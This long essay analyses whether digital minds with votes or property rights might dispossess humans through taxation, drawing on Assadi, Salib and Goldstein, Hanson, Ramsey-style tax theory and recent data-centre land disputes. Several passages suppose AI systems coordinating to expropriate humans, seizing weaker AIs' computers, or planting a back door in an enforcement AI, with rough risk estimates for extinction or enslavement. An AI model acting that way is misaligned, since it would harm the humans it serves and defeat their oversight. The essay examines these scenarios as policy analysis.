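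Another possibility is to guarantee each human 1,000 and divide the rest among digital minds. The guarantee would cost 10 trillion, the entire original pool but only a tenth of a pool of 100 trillion, and it would fit Paine's principle that newcomers should not make anyone worse off. Its political weakness is that humans who had exchanged their rent for a guaranteed dividend would depend on digital voters to keep paying it. Trammell and Ho think it may be too fatalistic to expect a state to abandon people whose labour it no longer needs, because developed countries already pay for many elderly and disabled people who don't work. That precedent may not apply to digital voters, since the voters in those countries are human.

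## The case that digital minds would leave human property alone

Some people who have considered the danger of lawful dispossession think self-interest would lead digital minds to let humans keep what they own. Guive Assadi made this case in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so his employer has a commercial interest in AI progress. His argument requires digital minds to own things and worry about keeping them, but not to like humans or want their labour.

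### Fear of being next

Assadi argues that secure property is a convention, not a human instinct, and that each owner benefits from it because other people follow it too. Hunter-gatherers expect a skilled hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, ostracise and sometimes murder one who refuses. Strong property rights came later, with large and complex economies, so he thinks minds without human instincts could have the same use for them.

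Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose property he puts at roughly 1 trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because everyone else would fear being next. People stop building things when they expect to lose them. He cites the Bolsheviks' "war communism" of 1918 to 1921, when the government nationalised industry and requisitioned crops. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60 per cent.

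The Russian collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because a civil war was going on at the same time and the Bolsheviks were taking property from people whose work the economy needed. Humans who lived on rent and dividends would do little or no work, so output might not fall at all if they lost everything. Daniel Filan raised much the same objection in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview for the podcast AXRP. Digital minds could take property only from owners who produce nothing.

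Assadi replied that each AI earning wages today will eventually fall behind newer models and live on its savings, just as humans do. If it helps establish a rule that idle owners lose their property, that rule will later apply to it too.

Digital minds' fear of being expropriated next would protect humans best once humans own little. Suppose humans own 1 per cent of all wealth, and digital minds seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each becomes about 1 per cent richer, but is worse off on average if the seizure adds more than one percentage point to its own chance of later losing everything. In this simple calculation the break-even risk always equals the human share of wealth, so when humans own half of everything, the fear would deter seizure only if the added risk were above 50 per cent. Early on, when humans own most of the wealth, they would have to rely more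 on digital minds' need for their cooperation.

Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagined the most capable ones did 60 per cent of the work and had nothing to fear. Assadi thought the AIs doing the other 40 per cent might strike or demand higher pay if they saw humans losing property. Filan answered that the strongest AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi suggested the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. They agreed that nobody knows how hard it would be to protect the computers.

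### Where Assadi expects the argument to fail

A single AI that outgrew the rest of the economy would have nobody to fear and no need to trade. This could happen if AI began to improve its own software very fast. Assadi gives such rapid improvement only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, partly because developers would not be able to build many more chips in that time.

The argument also fails if digital minds can coordinate almost perfectly. They could then agree to take human property, leave each other's alone and trust one another to stop there. Assadi doubts they could do this, because each would know things about its own strength that it couldn't safely reveal, and none could easily bind its future self. Exchanging code would not solve the problem, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The parties could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreement, but one of them might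 hide a back door in it.

Assadi told Filan that he put the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and maybe twice that if they didn't. He was estimating aloud, and first said 5 per cent before widening the range. He attributed much of the remaining risk to the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, would quickly surpass everyone else.

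Assadi's estimate counts a society as a success if it avoids extinction and slavery, even if it taxes families out of their homes, so it doesn't measure the danger of taxes. He expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose what they own.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property rights, but they expect trade with humans to keep the peace. They start with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or leave the other alone. Mutual peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1,000. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and leaves the opponent with nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than under mutual peace.

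Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Humans and AIs could then make small trades, with each side gaining 3 per trade. After 1,667 trades, each side would have gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

The sum leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally mean only that more trades were needed, but this holds only for patient players. If each trade is worth 0.06 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 5,000, and with any steeper discount an attack always yields more. Players who trade every day could therefore discount the future by about 20 per cent a year and still keep the peace, while those who trade once a year could discount it by only about 0.06 per cent. Because the payoffs are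 only illustrative, the model can show that trade might prevent an attack but not that it would.

A more serious difficulty is that humans need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour became worthless, trading resources would protect people only until they had traded them all away. They hope comparative advantage will keep human labour valuable for longer. Even an AI better at every task might pay humans to do the less valuable ones, because its own time is worth more elsewhere. Assadi's argument is meant to hold even after human labour has become worthless and humans are purely property owners.

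Salib and Goldstein's proposal has an advantage on taxes over the situation people fear, because they think political rights for AIs are "probably superfluous". An AI could therefore own a house without voting on anyone else's property tax. But their game has no move that resembles a tax. Attacking becomes unattractive in the game because it ends all future trade, whereas a tax leaves the other side alive and able to keep working and trading.

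### A good country to retire to

Robin Hanson made an older argument of this kind in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among vastly more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. A retiree has few skills to sell, so he cares more about whether the locals respect his property than about whether they value his work. Hanson thought that if robots used the same law to keep the peace with humans as among themselves, human "retirement income" could buy a comfortable, though not central, place in their world.

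But a foreign retiree still pays local taxes and usually has no say in them. Hanson came close to this problem when he discussed immigration, writing that natives of a democracy might worry that many newcomers would vote to overturn the law under which the natives prosper. His remedy was to prefer robots who, if they could vote at all, would vote like most other voters. This means choosing robots partly for their values, which he had hoped people could mostly ignore.

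Others argue from game theory that hard property rights are an equilibrium, a state that no player can gain by abandoning on its own, in a game with many players who can't be sure who will be powerful later. The equilibrium holds if the players dislike risk, or if they gain enough from investment, trade and specialisation. A group that could profit by robbing another might still refrain, because its own members would then face the same threat. Defenders point out that modern societies even tolerate the Amish. Sceptics answer that the result depends on how cautious and how specialised digital minds would be, and nobody has measured either.

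The Amish show that a majority can tolerate a small group that rejects much of its technology. But they farm, sell what they make and pay property tax like their neighbours, so their survival is weak evidence that owners who produce nothing could keep their property as their tax bills rise.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* asks why majorities today seldom dominate smaller groups and take their property, though they could. If the reasons apply to any agents or institutions, humans are probably safe. If the reasons include human empathy or conformism, the protection might disappear when the voters are no longer human. Assadi's argument depends on the first kind of reason.

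### From seizure to taxation

Most of these arguments are about somebody taking everything humans own, usually by force. But every existing property system already permits taxes, and Alaskans, for example, pay them without seeing them as the end of property rights. In Assadi's argument, humans are protected because confiscating their property would alarm other owners. A higher land tax would alarm those owners far less, so humans would have less protection against it.

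A tax also avoids the coordination problems that Assadi expects to hold digital minds back, because they would not all have to trust one another. A legislature needs only a majority to pass a tax, and the state then collects it even from those who voted against it. Assadi observes that total expropriation has tended to happen between peoples who shared no legal system, as when British settlers destroyed the society of the native Tasmanians. Sharing a legal system may well make violence less likely, but it also makes humans subject to that system's taxes.

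Assadi told Filan a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and turn the land into pasture. An adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to leave the Chinese at work and tax them instead. The Mongols spared the Chinese out of self-interest, because the Chinese produced what the Mongols taxed. Self-interest might not protect a family without wages, because a tax on its plot would raise as much money after the family had gone.

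Assadi's comparison of two American presidents bears more directly on taxes. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming, so that they could live on much less land and trade the rest for ploughs and training. Assadi called this a "semi-coerced sale" and guessed that farming would have required perhaps a tenth of their land. Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties and removed the Cherokees and other tribes to Oklahoma. Assadi considers that irrational as well as unjust, because it gave tribes further west good reason to distrust the United States.

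Filan asked Assadi whether he thought partial expropriation was always irrational too. Assadi said no. He thought Jefferson's plan had been economically rational, though he did not call it just and had already said he was no expert on the period.

This is a large concession, because a land tax resembles Jefferson's plan much more than Jackson's. Jefferson might have left the tribes a tenth of their land, which is also the share of its plot's value that the example family keeps under a 45 per cent land value tax.

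Cooperation did not protect the Cherokees either. By Assadi's account, they took up modern agriculture and a government modelled on the American one, but settlers kept moving onto their land and Jackson let the settlers take it. Filan worried that one breach could set off others. He imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting an expropriation, which would make the chance that at least one of 100 independent AIs did so about 39 per cent. Assadi found the possibility "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

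Whether digital minds would resist a tax on humans' property depends on what it taxes. If humans owned 10 per cent of all shares and digital minds owned the rest, a flat tax on shares that took 100 from humans would take 900 from digital minds. It would also take as much from a retired AI as from a retired person with the same holdings. Digital minds' fear of being expropriated next ought to keep that tax low. But if humans owned 95 per cent of residential land, a flat tax on that land would take only about 5 from digital minds for every 100 it took from humans, and an obsolete AI living on its shares would have little reason to object.

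Assadi could reply that the obsolete AI should fear the precedent, since the next legislature might tax whatever retired AIs own. That reply would be good if lawmakers announced that they were taxing humans for being idle, but it is weaker for a rise in an existing land tax, because governments already tax some kinds of property more heavily than others without frightening every owner. A smaller tax would not change the break-even risk much, because it reduces both each digital mind's gain and the loss it has to fear. But a routine tax rise may add almost nothing to the actual risk that digital minds later lose their own property.

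Humans would therefore be safest if they owned the same kinds of things as digital minds.

### Where the three cases part

People who fear these taxes, people who would welcome them and people who expect digital minds to hold back disagree partly about justice, but also about questions that evidence can help to settle. These include whether an efficient tax system would burden humans at all or fall mostly on the digital economy, and whether a family's income from shares would grow as fast as the tax on its home. They also disagree about whether a law that never mentions humans could still single them out. The history of how majorities have taxed wealthy or weak minorities offers evidence about whether anyone would use a law that way. If digital voters did want such a tax, a family's last protection would depend on whether limits set by a constitution or a court held.

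## Would an efficient tax system put the burden on humans?

Economists call a tax efficient if it raises a given sum with as little waste as possible. The waste comes from people changing what they do to avoid the tax. From 1696 to 1851 Britain taxed houses that had more than a handful of windows, and *Commodity Taxation*, a textbook chapter, mentions that some old houses still have the windows their owners bricked up to escape it. The occupants lost daylight and the treasury collected nothing from the bricked-up windows. A tax wastes less when taxpayers can't easily change what they do, so an efficient tax system puts more of the burden on whatever can't easily avoid it, which might be humans rather than software.

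### Ramsey's rule

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* (1927), Frank Ramsey supposed that a government must raise a fixed sum by taxing some or all of the things people buy, at rates that may differ. He asked which rates would do the least harm. He ignored differences between rich and poor, and assumed competitive markets and no foreign trade.

His answer was that taxes should reduce purchases of every good by the same proportion. If people will hardly cut back on a good, it takes a high tax to achieve this. Textbooks often give a simpler version, which assumes a single consumer, constant production costs and no effect of one good's price on demand for another. For a good that costs 1 before tax,

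t / (1 + t) = k / elasticity,

where t is the tax and the elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The number k is the same for every good and is larger when the government needs more revenue. If k is 0.1, the last pound of revenue costs the consumer about 1.11 pounds' worth of wellbeing. A good with an elasticity of 0.2 then bears a tax of 100 per cent, and a good with an elasticity of 2 bears about 5 per cent.

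People keep buying necessities when prices rise, so Ramsey's rule puts higher taxes on bread than on yachts. Stiglitz (2015) called this "distinctly unpleasant" in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*. He also pointed out that if everyone were identical, as in Ramsey's model, the government could charge each person the same lump sum, which nobody could avoid by buying less. Efficiency alone would therefore favour a poll tax, an equal yearly charge on every resident. Governments tax goods instead because a poll tax is hardest on the poor.

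Ramsey's original formula also took account of supply. Prosper Australia, a group that campaigns for land taxes, quotes his conclusion that if the supply of something is completely fixed, "the whole of the revenue should be collected off it". Land is the obvious example. Stiglitz agrees that a government should tax rents before using taxes that distort people's choices. This is the efficiency part of Henry George's case.

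### Taxpayers who can leave

Ramsey's assumption of no foreign trade meant that nobody in his model could escape a tax by crossing a border. If taxpayers can leave, there is a limit to what a government can collect from them. Suppose the tax base shrinks by e per cent whenever the share that taxpayers keep falls by 1 per cent. The rate that raises the most revenue is then

1 / (1 + e),

which is 80 per cent if e is 0.25 and 20 per cent if e is 4. At those rates, a base that was worth 100 before tax yields about 53 if it is hard to move and only 8 if it is easy to move. Taxing the mobile base at 80 per cent would drive nearly all of it away and raise about 0.1. These rates are ceilings, and a government that cared about its taxpayers would stop well short of them.

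A digital mind might move abroad by sending a file, or stay where it is and run new copies elsewhere. A human has to move physically, leaving a home and perhaps relatives. Humans would probably be closer to 0.25 and digital minds closer to 4, but both figures are only illustrations.

Taxes might also reduce the number of digital minds even if none of them moved. *Taxation and the Vanishing Labor Market in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2020) considers workers whose wages only just keep them alive. A tax on those wages shrinks the population until the survivors can again live on what they take home. Korinek concluded that taxing such workers would be as wasteful as taxing machines. He was writing about humans, but the argument also fits Hanson's subsistence-wage ems. An efficient government would not tax those wages, and Korinek names the owners of land and other fixed resources as natural candidates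 to tax instead.

But software needs hardware, and nobody can easily move a data centre once it's built. If servers abroad are full, the minds running in it can't leave in large numbers either. Suppose a data centre cost 100 million to build and earns 20 million a year above its running costs for seven years. If the government takes 15 million a year, the owner will keep the centre open because it still makes 5 million a year. But 35 million over seven years doesn't repay the 100 million, so nobody will build another one there. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, warn against heavy taxes on capital that only looks fixed in the short run. A government could therefore tax the digital economy heavily for a few years, but it could tax land indefinitely.

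### Evidence from globalisation

Firms and well-paid workers have already become more mobile than other taxpayers. In *The Taxing Deed of Globalization*, Egger, Nigai and Strecker (2019) studied how this changed taxes on workers' earnings in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They found that between 1994 and 2007 globalisation raised the tax burden of the middle class and cut that of the top 1 per cent of workers by 0.59 to 1.45 percentage points.

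Taxes affect trade and migration, so a simple comparison of open and closed countries could confuse cause and effect. In their 2016 draft, Egger, Nigai and Strecker tried to avoid this by working out the barriers between each pair of countries from trade and migration flows, using ratios that cancel out each country's wages and production costs. They then used the barriers to predict how open each country would be, and compared the predictions with tax data for 65 countries from 1980 to 2007.

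The draft argues that when firms and high earners can move, governments fall back on taxing property, wealth, consumption and the earnings of workers who are less able to leave. A human family without wages would still own property and consume. The draft also cites research finding that younger and better-paid people are more likely than average to move within a country in response to income tax.

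The shift since 1994 is in the direction that people who fear dispossession would expect, but a change of about one percentage point is far less serious than losing a home. Before 1994 the effect was the opposite, with more open countries taxing high earners more progressively, so mobility evidently doesn't determine by itself who pays. Digital minds might be far more mobile than any banker, which could make the effect larger, but the study can't show how much larger. It also measured taxes on earnings, so it offers only indirect evidence about taxes on land.

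### Land that stays and people who stay

Land and people are both hard to move, and it is easy to confuse a tax on one with a tax on the other.

The owner bears the loss from a land tax, so the example family can't escape it by emigrating, and a digital landowner can't escape it by copying itself abroad. A person who owns no land pays nothing. The family could protect itself by exchanging its land for shares before anyone expected the tax.

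A poll tax is different because a family can't reduce it by owning different things. If the government charged every resident 10,000 a year, a family of four with an income of 25,000 would owe 40,000. It would have to emigrate, if another country would take it. A digital mind could register abroad and serve the same customers over a network. Other taxes on residence, and taxes on necessities, would also fall mainly on those who can't leave.

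A government could go further and tax people for being human. Stiglitz explains that governments can't observe everything they would like to tax, so in theory they could base taxes on visible traits that people can't change, such as age, when those traits are a good guide to what is hidden. Having a biological body is such a trait. Taxing it would cause little waste in the economists' sense, even if it ruined the people who paid.

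An efficient land tax would therefore burden humans only to the extent that they own land. Lawmakers would tax humans as such on efficiency grounds only if they ignored the harm to them, because governments today reject poll taxes out of concern for the poor.

### A tax system without wages

Korinek and Lockwood work out what an efficient tax system would look like as human labour loses its value. They begin with a period in which labour's value is declining but humans still account for most consumption.

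Labour taxes stop being much use. In their model, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their working hours when their pay after tax falls. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50 per cent of output when capital receives a third of income, roughly as it does now. When capital receives nine tenths, the maximum is below 10 per cent.

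Korinek and Lockwood would rely on a consumption tax instead. They prove that, at a constant rate, it has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. A 25 per cent consumption tax is equivalent to a 20 per cent tax on both wages and existing wealth. The example family spends its whole income of 25,000 a year, so after the tax it can buy only 20,000 worth of goods. It would be just as badly off if the government had taken 100,000 of its 500,000 in shares, since the remaining 400,000 would yield 20,000 a year.

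For people who live on assets, a consumption tax works like a levy on wealth. Korinek and Lockwood set aside a direct levy on existing wealth, partly because people could object to it as "a form of expropriation", but they acknowledge that an unexpected rise in a consumption tax has a similar effect. A legislature might well vote for a higher sales tax even if it would never vote to take a fifth of every family's shares.

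The tax rate could also be very high. If nobody works, the tax can't discourage work, and a constant rate doesn't discourage saving either. In the model's extreme case, the government taxes away nearly all private spending power and returns the revenue in equal shares, so everyone consumes the same amount. Korinek and Lockwood note that evasion and administrative costs would prevent this in practice. The family would lose its advantage over poorer people but could live on the payments, as long as the government kept making them.

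Ramsey's rules would also matter more than they do now. Economists today mostly recommend taxing all goods at about the same rate, because the fear of discouraging work keeps taxes fairly low, so the waste from uniform rates is small. With no work to discourage, taxes could rise and that waste would grow. Some goods are easier than others to buy untaxed, and a uniform tax pushes people to spend time instead of money, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that higher taxes on the goods people use in time-consuming activities could offset this. Retired humans would have a lot of time, so they might pay more tax on goods such as garden tools and fishing rods.

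Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily throughout, and in theory at close to 100 per cent if a government could identify them. Besides land, they list radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. Much of this would belong to the digital economy, so an efficient tax system would not fall only on human homes. But if humans own the AI companies when the tax takes effect, taxing monopoly profits would lower the value of their shares and could still leave human families poorer.

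Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly once AI systems own all the capital and consumption taxes raise little. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the human discount rate of about 4 per cent, which is how much less people value next year's wellbeing than this year's. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years and AI capital returns 20 per cent, the best tax rate is about 11 per cent.

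### Whose welfare counts

These results assume that humans set the taxes. In the harvesting model, the AI owns everything and its welfare is given no weight. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, which assesses an earlier draft, Weinzierl (2025) asked why an AI that humans didn't control would "allow" them to tax its owners.

If digital minds set the taxes instead and gave humans no weight, the harvesting model would offer humans little protection. The tax in that model stays low because humans consume whatever the government takes, so that wealth stops growing. A digital government could take shares from humans and give them to digital minds that reinvested the returns. The wealth would then keep growing, so the government would have no reason to stop at 4 per cent.

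Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees revived Ramsey's problem in 1971 and helped to extend it to people with different incomes. The number k in Ramsey's rule then depends on who buys the good. If the goods are independent, as before, k equals 1 minus the value lawmakers place on an extra pound for the buyers, relative to a pound of public revenue. If that value is 0.9, k is 0.1 and the earlier tax rates apply. If it is above 1, because the buyers are poor and lawmakers care about them, k is negative and the good gets a subsidy. *Commodity Taxation* reports one calculation from Indian survey data, in which a person with half the income had four times the weight. The resulting policy was small subsidies for cereals and milk but a tax of about 35 per cent on edible oils.

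If lawmakers cared nothing for the buyers, k would be 1. A good with an elasticity of 2 would then bear a tax of 100 per cent instead of 5 per cent. For a necessity with an elasticity of 0.2, the formula sets no limit, because every increase raises more revenue until people run out of money or find a substitute. Lawmakers could therefore use Ramsey's formula to justify either a subsidy on bread or a ruinous tax on it, depending on how much they cared about the buyers.

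Digital lawmakers could also favour their own kind by classing digital minds as businesses rather than consumers. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, an efficient government taxes what consumers buy but not what businesses use as inputs. Korinek and Lockwood follow this principle when they recommend taxing AI services only in final use while humans remain the main consumers. A digital mind classed as a consumer would pay tax on its power, just as a family pays tax on its food and heating, but one classed as a business would pay no tax on its power or hardware because they would count as inputs.

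Economists could start to answer part of this now by measuring how much computing moves abroad within a year and over a decade when one country raises taxes on it. The answer would change if governments agreed on a common minimum tax, since digital minds would gain less by moving. To work out who bore the burden, economists would also need to know who owned the land and the AI companies when the taxes rose.

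Nobody can measure today how much a future digital majority would care about humans, but its tax laws would be some evidence. If digital landowners paid the same rates as human ones, digital minds paid tax on their own consumption, and humans received a fair share of the revenue, even a high land tax would be weak evidence of hostility. Exemptions that only digital minds could use would be much more worrying.

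## Could people keep paying as their land becomes more valuable?

If ground rent rose tenfold, the example family would own 3 million in land and shares, of which the plot would make up 2.5 million. A 5 per cent land value tax on the plot would come to 125,000 a year, five times the income from the shares, so the family could not afford to stay there.

A family with a large plot could sell part of it. Selling 45 per cent would bring in 1.125 million, which would earn 56,250 a year if invested in shares. The tax on the remaining land would be 68,750, so the family would have 12,500 a year to live on, the same as before the rise. A family in a flat, or in a house that fills most of its plot, has no land it could sell separately.

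A heavier tax would remove the gain from selling as well. If the government took all the ground rent, the tax would be 250,000 a year and nobody would pay to buy the site. The family would leave with its shares and whatever the house sold for, which might be nothing if the next user wanted the space for servers.

### Would human land rise in value?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel give reasons to doubt that ordinary homes would become more valuable. The median American house costs about $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the price must therefore come from the building or, in a city, from being near other people. They expect both to matter less once machines do the work. The very rich might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, but they would not want a million family houses around Kansas City.

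If they are right, the tax would be easy to pay. If the ground rent of the family's plot fell from 25,000 to 5,000, the plot would be worth 50,000 and the tax would be 2,500 a year. The family could stay, though it would have lost most of its land wealth without any increase in tax. Many families would have little to make up for that loss. Real estate is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

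Trammell and Patel acknowledge that land might eventually become much more valuable if people or machines began to cover the world with solar panels and robot factories. They think this could be a long way off. In a few places, though, buyers already pay far more for land that can hold servers than anyone would pay to live on it.

### What data centres pay

*Servers Over Shelter*, from the American home builders' lobby NAHB, lists some of the largest deals. In November 2025 an investor paid about 6.3 million dollars an acre for 97 acres in Loudoun County, Virginia, where the median price of land was about 125,000 dollars an acre. NAHB concedes that the median is not a perfect comparison, because it covers the whole county and not just sites ready for development.

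The gap is much smaller for suburban homes. In March 2026 a developer reportedly began offering homeowners in Ashburn, also in Loudoun County, about 4.4 million dollars an acre. At that rate a quarter-acre plot would sell for 1.1 million dollars, which is about 1.5 times the median Northern Virginia home price of 750,000 dollars and far less than a tenfold rise.

Rural owners have seen larger multiples. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, one family sold 173 acres for 10.2 million dollars, 17 times the estimated market value, according to Urban Milwaukee's *In a Wisconsin Land Rush, Data Centers Made Them Millionaires* (2026). Ryan Nowak got 1.3 million dollars more than market value for his 65 acres but regretted selling. He said the deal had looked fine on paper "until you go to replace what you had", and he now lives on an acre and a half.

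Nowak could have refused, as others have. Farm Policy News' *Farmers increasingly rejecting data center bids for land* (2026) describes an 82-year-old owner of 650 acres who told buyers' agents she was not for sale, and other landowners who turned down more than 120,000 dollars an acre. A land value tax would make refusing expensive. At the example's 5 per cent discount rate, land worth 120,000 dollars an acre without the tax would be worth 60,000 with it, and the owner would owe 3,000 dollars an acre every year.

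### The most profitable legal use

Assessors estimate what a property would sell for. When they value land at its "highest and best use", they consider which physically possible, financially realistic and legal use would bring the highest price, regardless of how the owner uses the land. Land with a house on it is therefore valued as a data-centre site if the law allows a data centre there and that use would bring the highest price.

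Landowners at the Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia faced higher taxes before they had been paid for their land. They had agreed to sell to data-centre companies, but the buyers would not have to pay until the rezoning was beyond appeal. The county approved the rezoning in December 2023, and neighbours sued. Data Center Dynamics' *Prince William landowners sue county over increased tax due to Digital Gateway* reports that the assessed value of one 76.5-acre parcel rose from 1.62 million dollars in 2023 to over 25 million in 2024, while its owner was still waiting for the money.

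That was probably the reduced figure. Potomac Local News' *Complaints spark 2nd review of PW Digital Gateway area property values* (2024) reports that the county lowered its valuation from 1.5 million dollars an acre to 329,000, and valued the houses due for demolition at 100 dollars each. Bristow Beat's *Prince William County Discounts Real Estate Assessment of Digital Gateway Properties* gives a different account, in which some assessments fell to 2 per cent of their previous value.

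The owners also lost a tax reduction for farmland and had to repay five years of it, according to Green Risks' blog post *The Digital Gateway* (2025). By early 2025 they had left at least 1.9 million dollars unpaid. In the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 02/14/2025 Counties Cities and Towns* (2025), one owner claimed, without offering proof, that their yearly tax bill had risen from 8,000 to 600,000 dollars and that the county was threatening foreclosure. Other residents replied that the landowners stood to make tens of millions and wanted a handout. Legislators killed a bill that would have delayed the tax increase.

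In March 2026 an appeals court declared the rezoning void because the county had not advertised the hearing properly. Both companies then gave up, the second in July, according to *QTS drops appeal, ending plans for massive Prince William County data center* (Soisson, 2026). The owners therefore never received the price on which the county had taxed them.

These owners had chosen to sell, so a tax did not drive them from their homes. But the county multiplied their assessments without needing to raise the tax rate, by changing what they could legally do with the land. A digital majority could do the same to human owners by allowing servers in residential districts, and could describe this as giving the owners more freedom. Zoning that allows only houses would keep both the price and the tax down.

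### Neighbours who never asked to sell

It is much less clear that a data centre raises the tax on nearby homes. Jesse Blackmon, the chief appraiser of Young County, Texas, expects little effect from the high prices that developers paid there. He told the Olney Enterprise, in *Data center land sales unlikely to drive property values*, that the sales were too far outside the normal range to serve as a guide to other land, except perhaps adjacent plots. In *Data center boom shifts rural property valuations*, Ahmed describes little immediate effect on home prices so far.

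Higher land values would not always mean higher tax bills. Utah, for instance, generally lets a local government collect only as much property tax from existing property as it did the year before, so the tax rate falls when values rise. Maddy Oritt, a public finance researcher, explained the rule in KPCW's *Experts say data centers could result in volatile property taxes* (2026). If every property in a district rose tenfold in value, the rate would fall to a tenth and nobody would pay more. The rule gives less protection to a family whose land rises in value faster than everyone else's. If the example plot rose tenfold while the average property rose fourfold, the family's bill would rise from 12,500 to 31,250, still more than its income.

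Data centres have lowered many homeowners' taxes because the centres' buildings and equipment add to the tax base. Loudoun County has cut its property taxes by roughly 30 per cent in a decade with revenue from about 250 data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *How data centers are rewriting homeowners' property tax and power bills* (2026), an article by the company Ownwell. The article cites a technology trade group's estimate that the typical Loudoun homeowner would otherwise pay about 5,800 dollars more a year.

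Homeowners benefit only while governments tax the equipment. Effingham County in Georgia has promised to halve OpenAI's property tax for 15 years, and Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax. Oritt says the chips and racks can be worth three or four times as much as the building. A digital majority that exempted this equipment would have to raise the money from other sources.

### Assessors' errors

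Assessors often get values wrong, and the errors can fall on one group more than another. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) compared homeowners with the same local governments and tax rates. Black and Hispanic residents bore a tax burden 10 to 13 per cent higher for the same public services. The data cover 118 million American homes and 75,000 taxing bodies, so the gap is not limited to a few cities. It averages 300 to 390 dollars a year, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Yet another source of inequality*.

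Just over half the gap arises between neighbourhoods, because assessments reflect neighbourhood differences less than market prices do. Suppose two similar houses sell for 200,000 and 300,000 because one is in a less popular area, but the assessor values both at 250,000. A 1 per cent tax takes 2,500 from each owner, which is 1.25 per cent of the cheaper house's price and 0.83 per cent of the more expensive one's. Black and Hispanic owners more often have the cheaper house. Appeals add to the gap because both their use and their results differ by race.

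This can happen without anyone intending it, even under a neutral tax law. If human owners were in a similar position under digital assessors, a 13 per cent excess would raise the example family's bill from 12,500 to about 14,100. That would hurt, but it is far less dangerous than a tenfold rise in rent. Deliberate bias could be much larger.

### When owners can't pay

In *Gentrification, Property Tax Limitation, and Displacement* (2018), Isaac Martin and Kevin Beck studied whether rising taxes displaced homeowners. They combined a long-running survey of American families with data on neighbourhoods and state tax limits. They found some evidence that property taxes could force homeowners to move, but no sign that this happened more often in gentrifying neighbourhoods than elsewhere. The people they found to be displaced by gentrification were tenants.

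This is reassuring about present taxes, which in most of the United States are around 1 per cent of a home's value or a little more. It is weaker evidence about whether people could pay a 5 per cent tax on land that has risen tenfold in value, and most of the homeowners in the survey could draw on wages or pensions.

Detroit had a wave of foreclosures for nearly the opposite reason. Home values had collapsed, but the city had not lowered its assessments to match. Bernadette Atuahene and Christopher Berry estimated in *Taxed Out* (2019) that illegally high assessments caused about a tenth of the tax foreclosures there between 2011 and 2015, when about one property in four went through foreclosure. So families without cash can also lose cheap homes to taxes if the assessments are wrong.

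### Four ways to let owners stay

Governments already have several rules to protect people whose property is valuable relative to their income. The table shows how each would apply to the example family after its ground rent has risen to 250,000.

| Rule | Family's yearly payment | Yearly revenue the government forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| No relief | 125,000 | 0 |
| Assessment may rise 2% a year, after 20 years | 18,600 | 106,400 |
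| Assessment as a home, at the old value | 12,500 | 112,500 |
| Tax limited to half of income | 12,500 | 112,500 |
| Full deferral | 0 until sale | 0 if the plot covers the debt |

California's Proposition 13, which voters passed in 1978, is the best-known limit on assessments. It holds the basic property tax to 1 per cent of assessed value, and lets that value rise by at most 2 per cent a year until the property changes hands or the owner builds on it. With the same 2 per cent cap, the example family's bill under the 5 per cent tax would reach only 18,600 after 20 years. But if the family's share income stayed at 25,000, the tax would take all of it after 35 years.

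The cost falls on newcomers, who pay tax on their purchase price while long-established neighbours pay on an old value. The rule also discourages owners from moving, because they would lose their low assessment. In a digital society it might favour digital minds over humans. California's limit covers business property, and a digital owner that never died and never sold could keep its old assessment for centuries, while land owned by humans would change hands at least once a generation.

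Caps may also reduce the harm from biased assessments. Avenancio-León and Howard (2022), in *Assessment Caps and the Racial Assessment Gap*, found that legal limits on assessment growth were associated with smaller racial differences in property tax, especially in poor neighbourhoods and those with many minority residents. The caps may not explain all of this association.

Use-value assessment taxes land according to its current use, even if another use would be more profitable. American states commonly value farmland by what it can earn as a farm, and many recover some of the forgone tax if the owner converts it, as Prince William County did. A similar rule for homes would keep the example family's bill at 12,500 however much the servers' owners might offer for the land. It would also remove the pressure that George wanted to put on owners of idle land. Speculators can also use the farmland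 rule to lower their taxes, by keeping a few cows on land they plan to sell for development.

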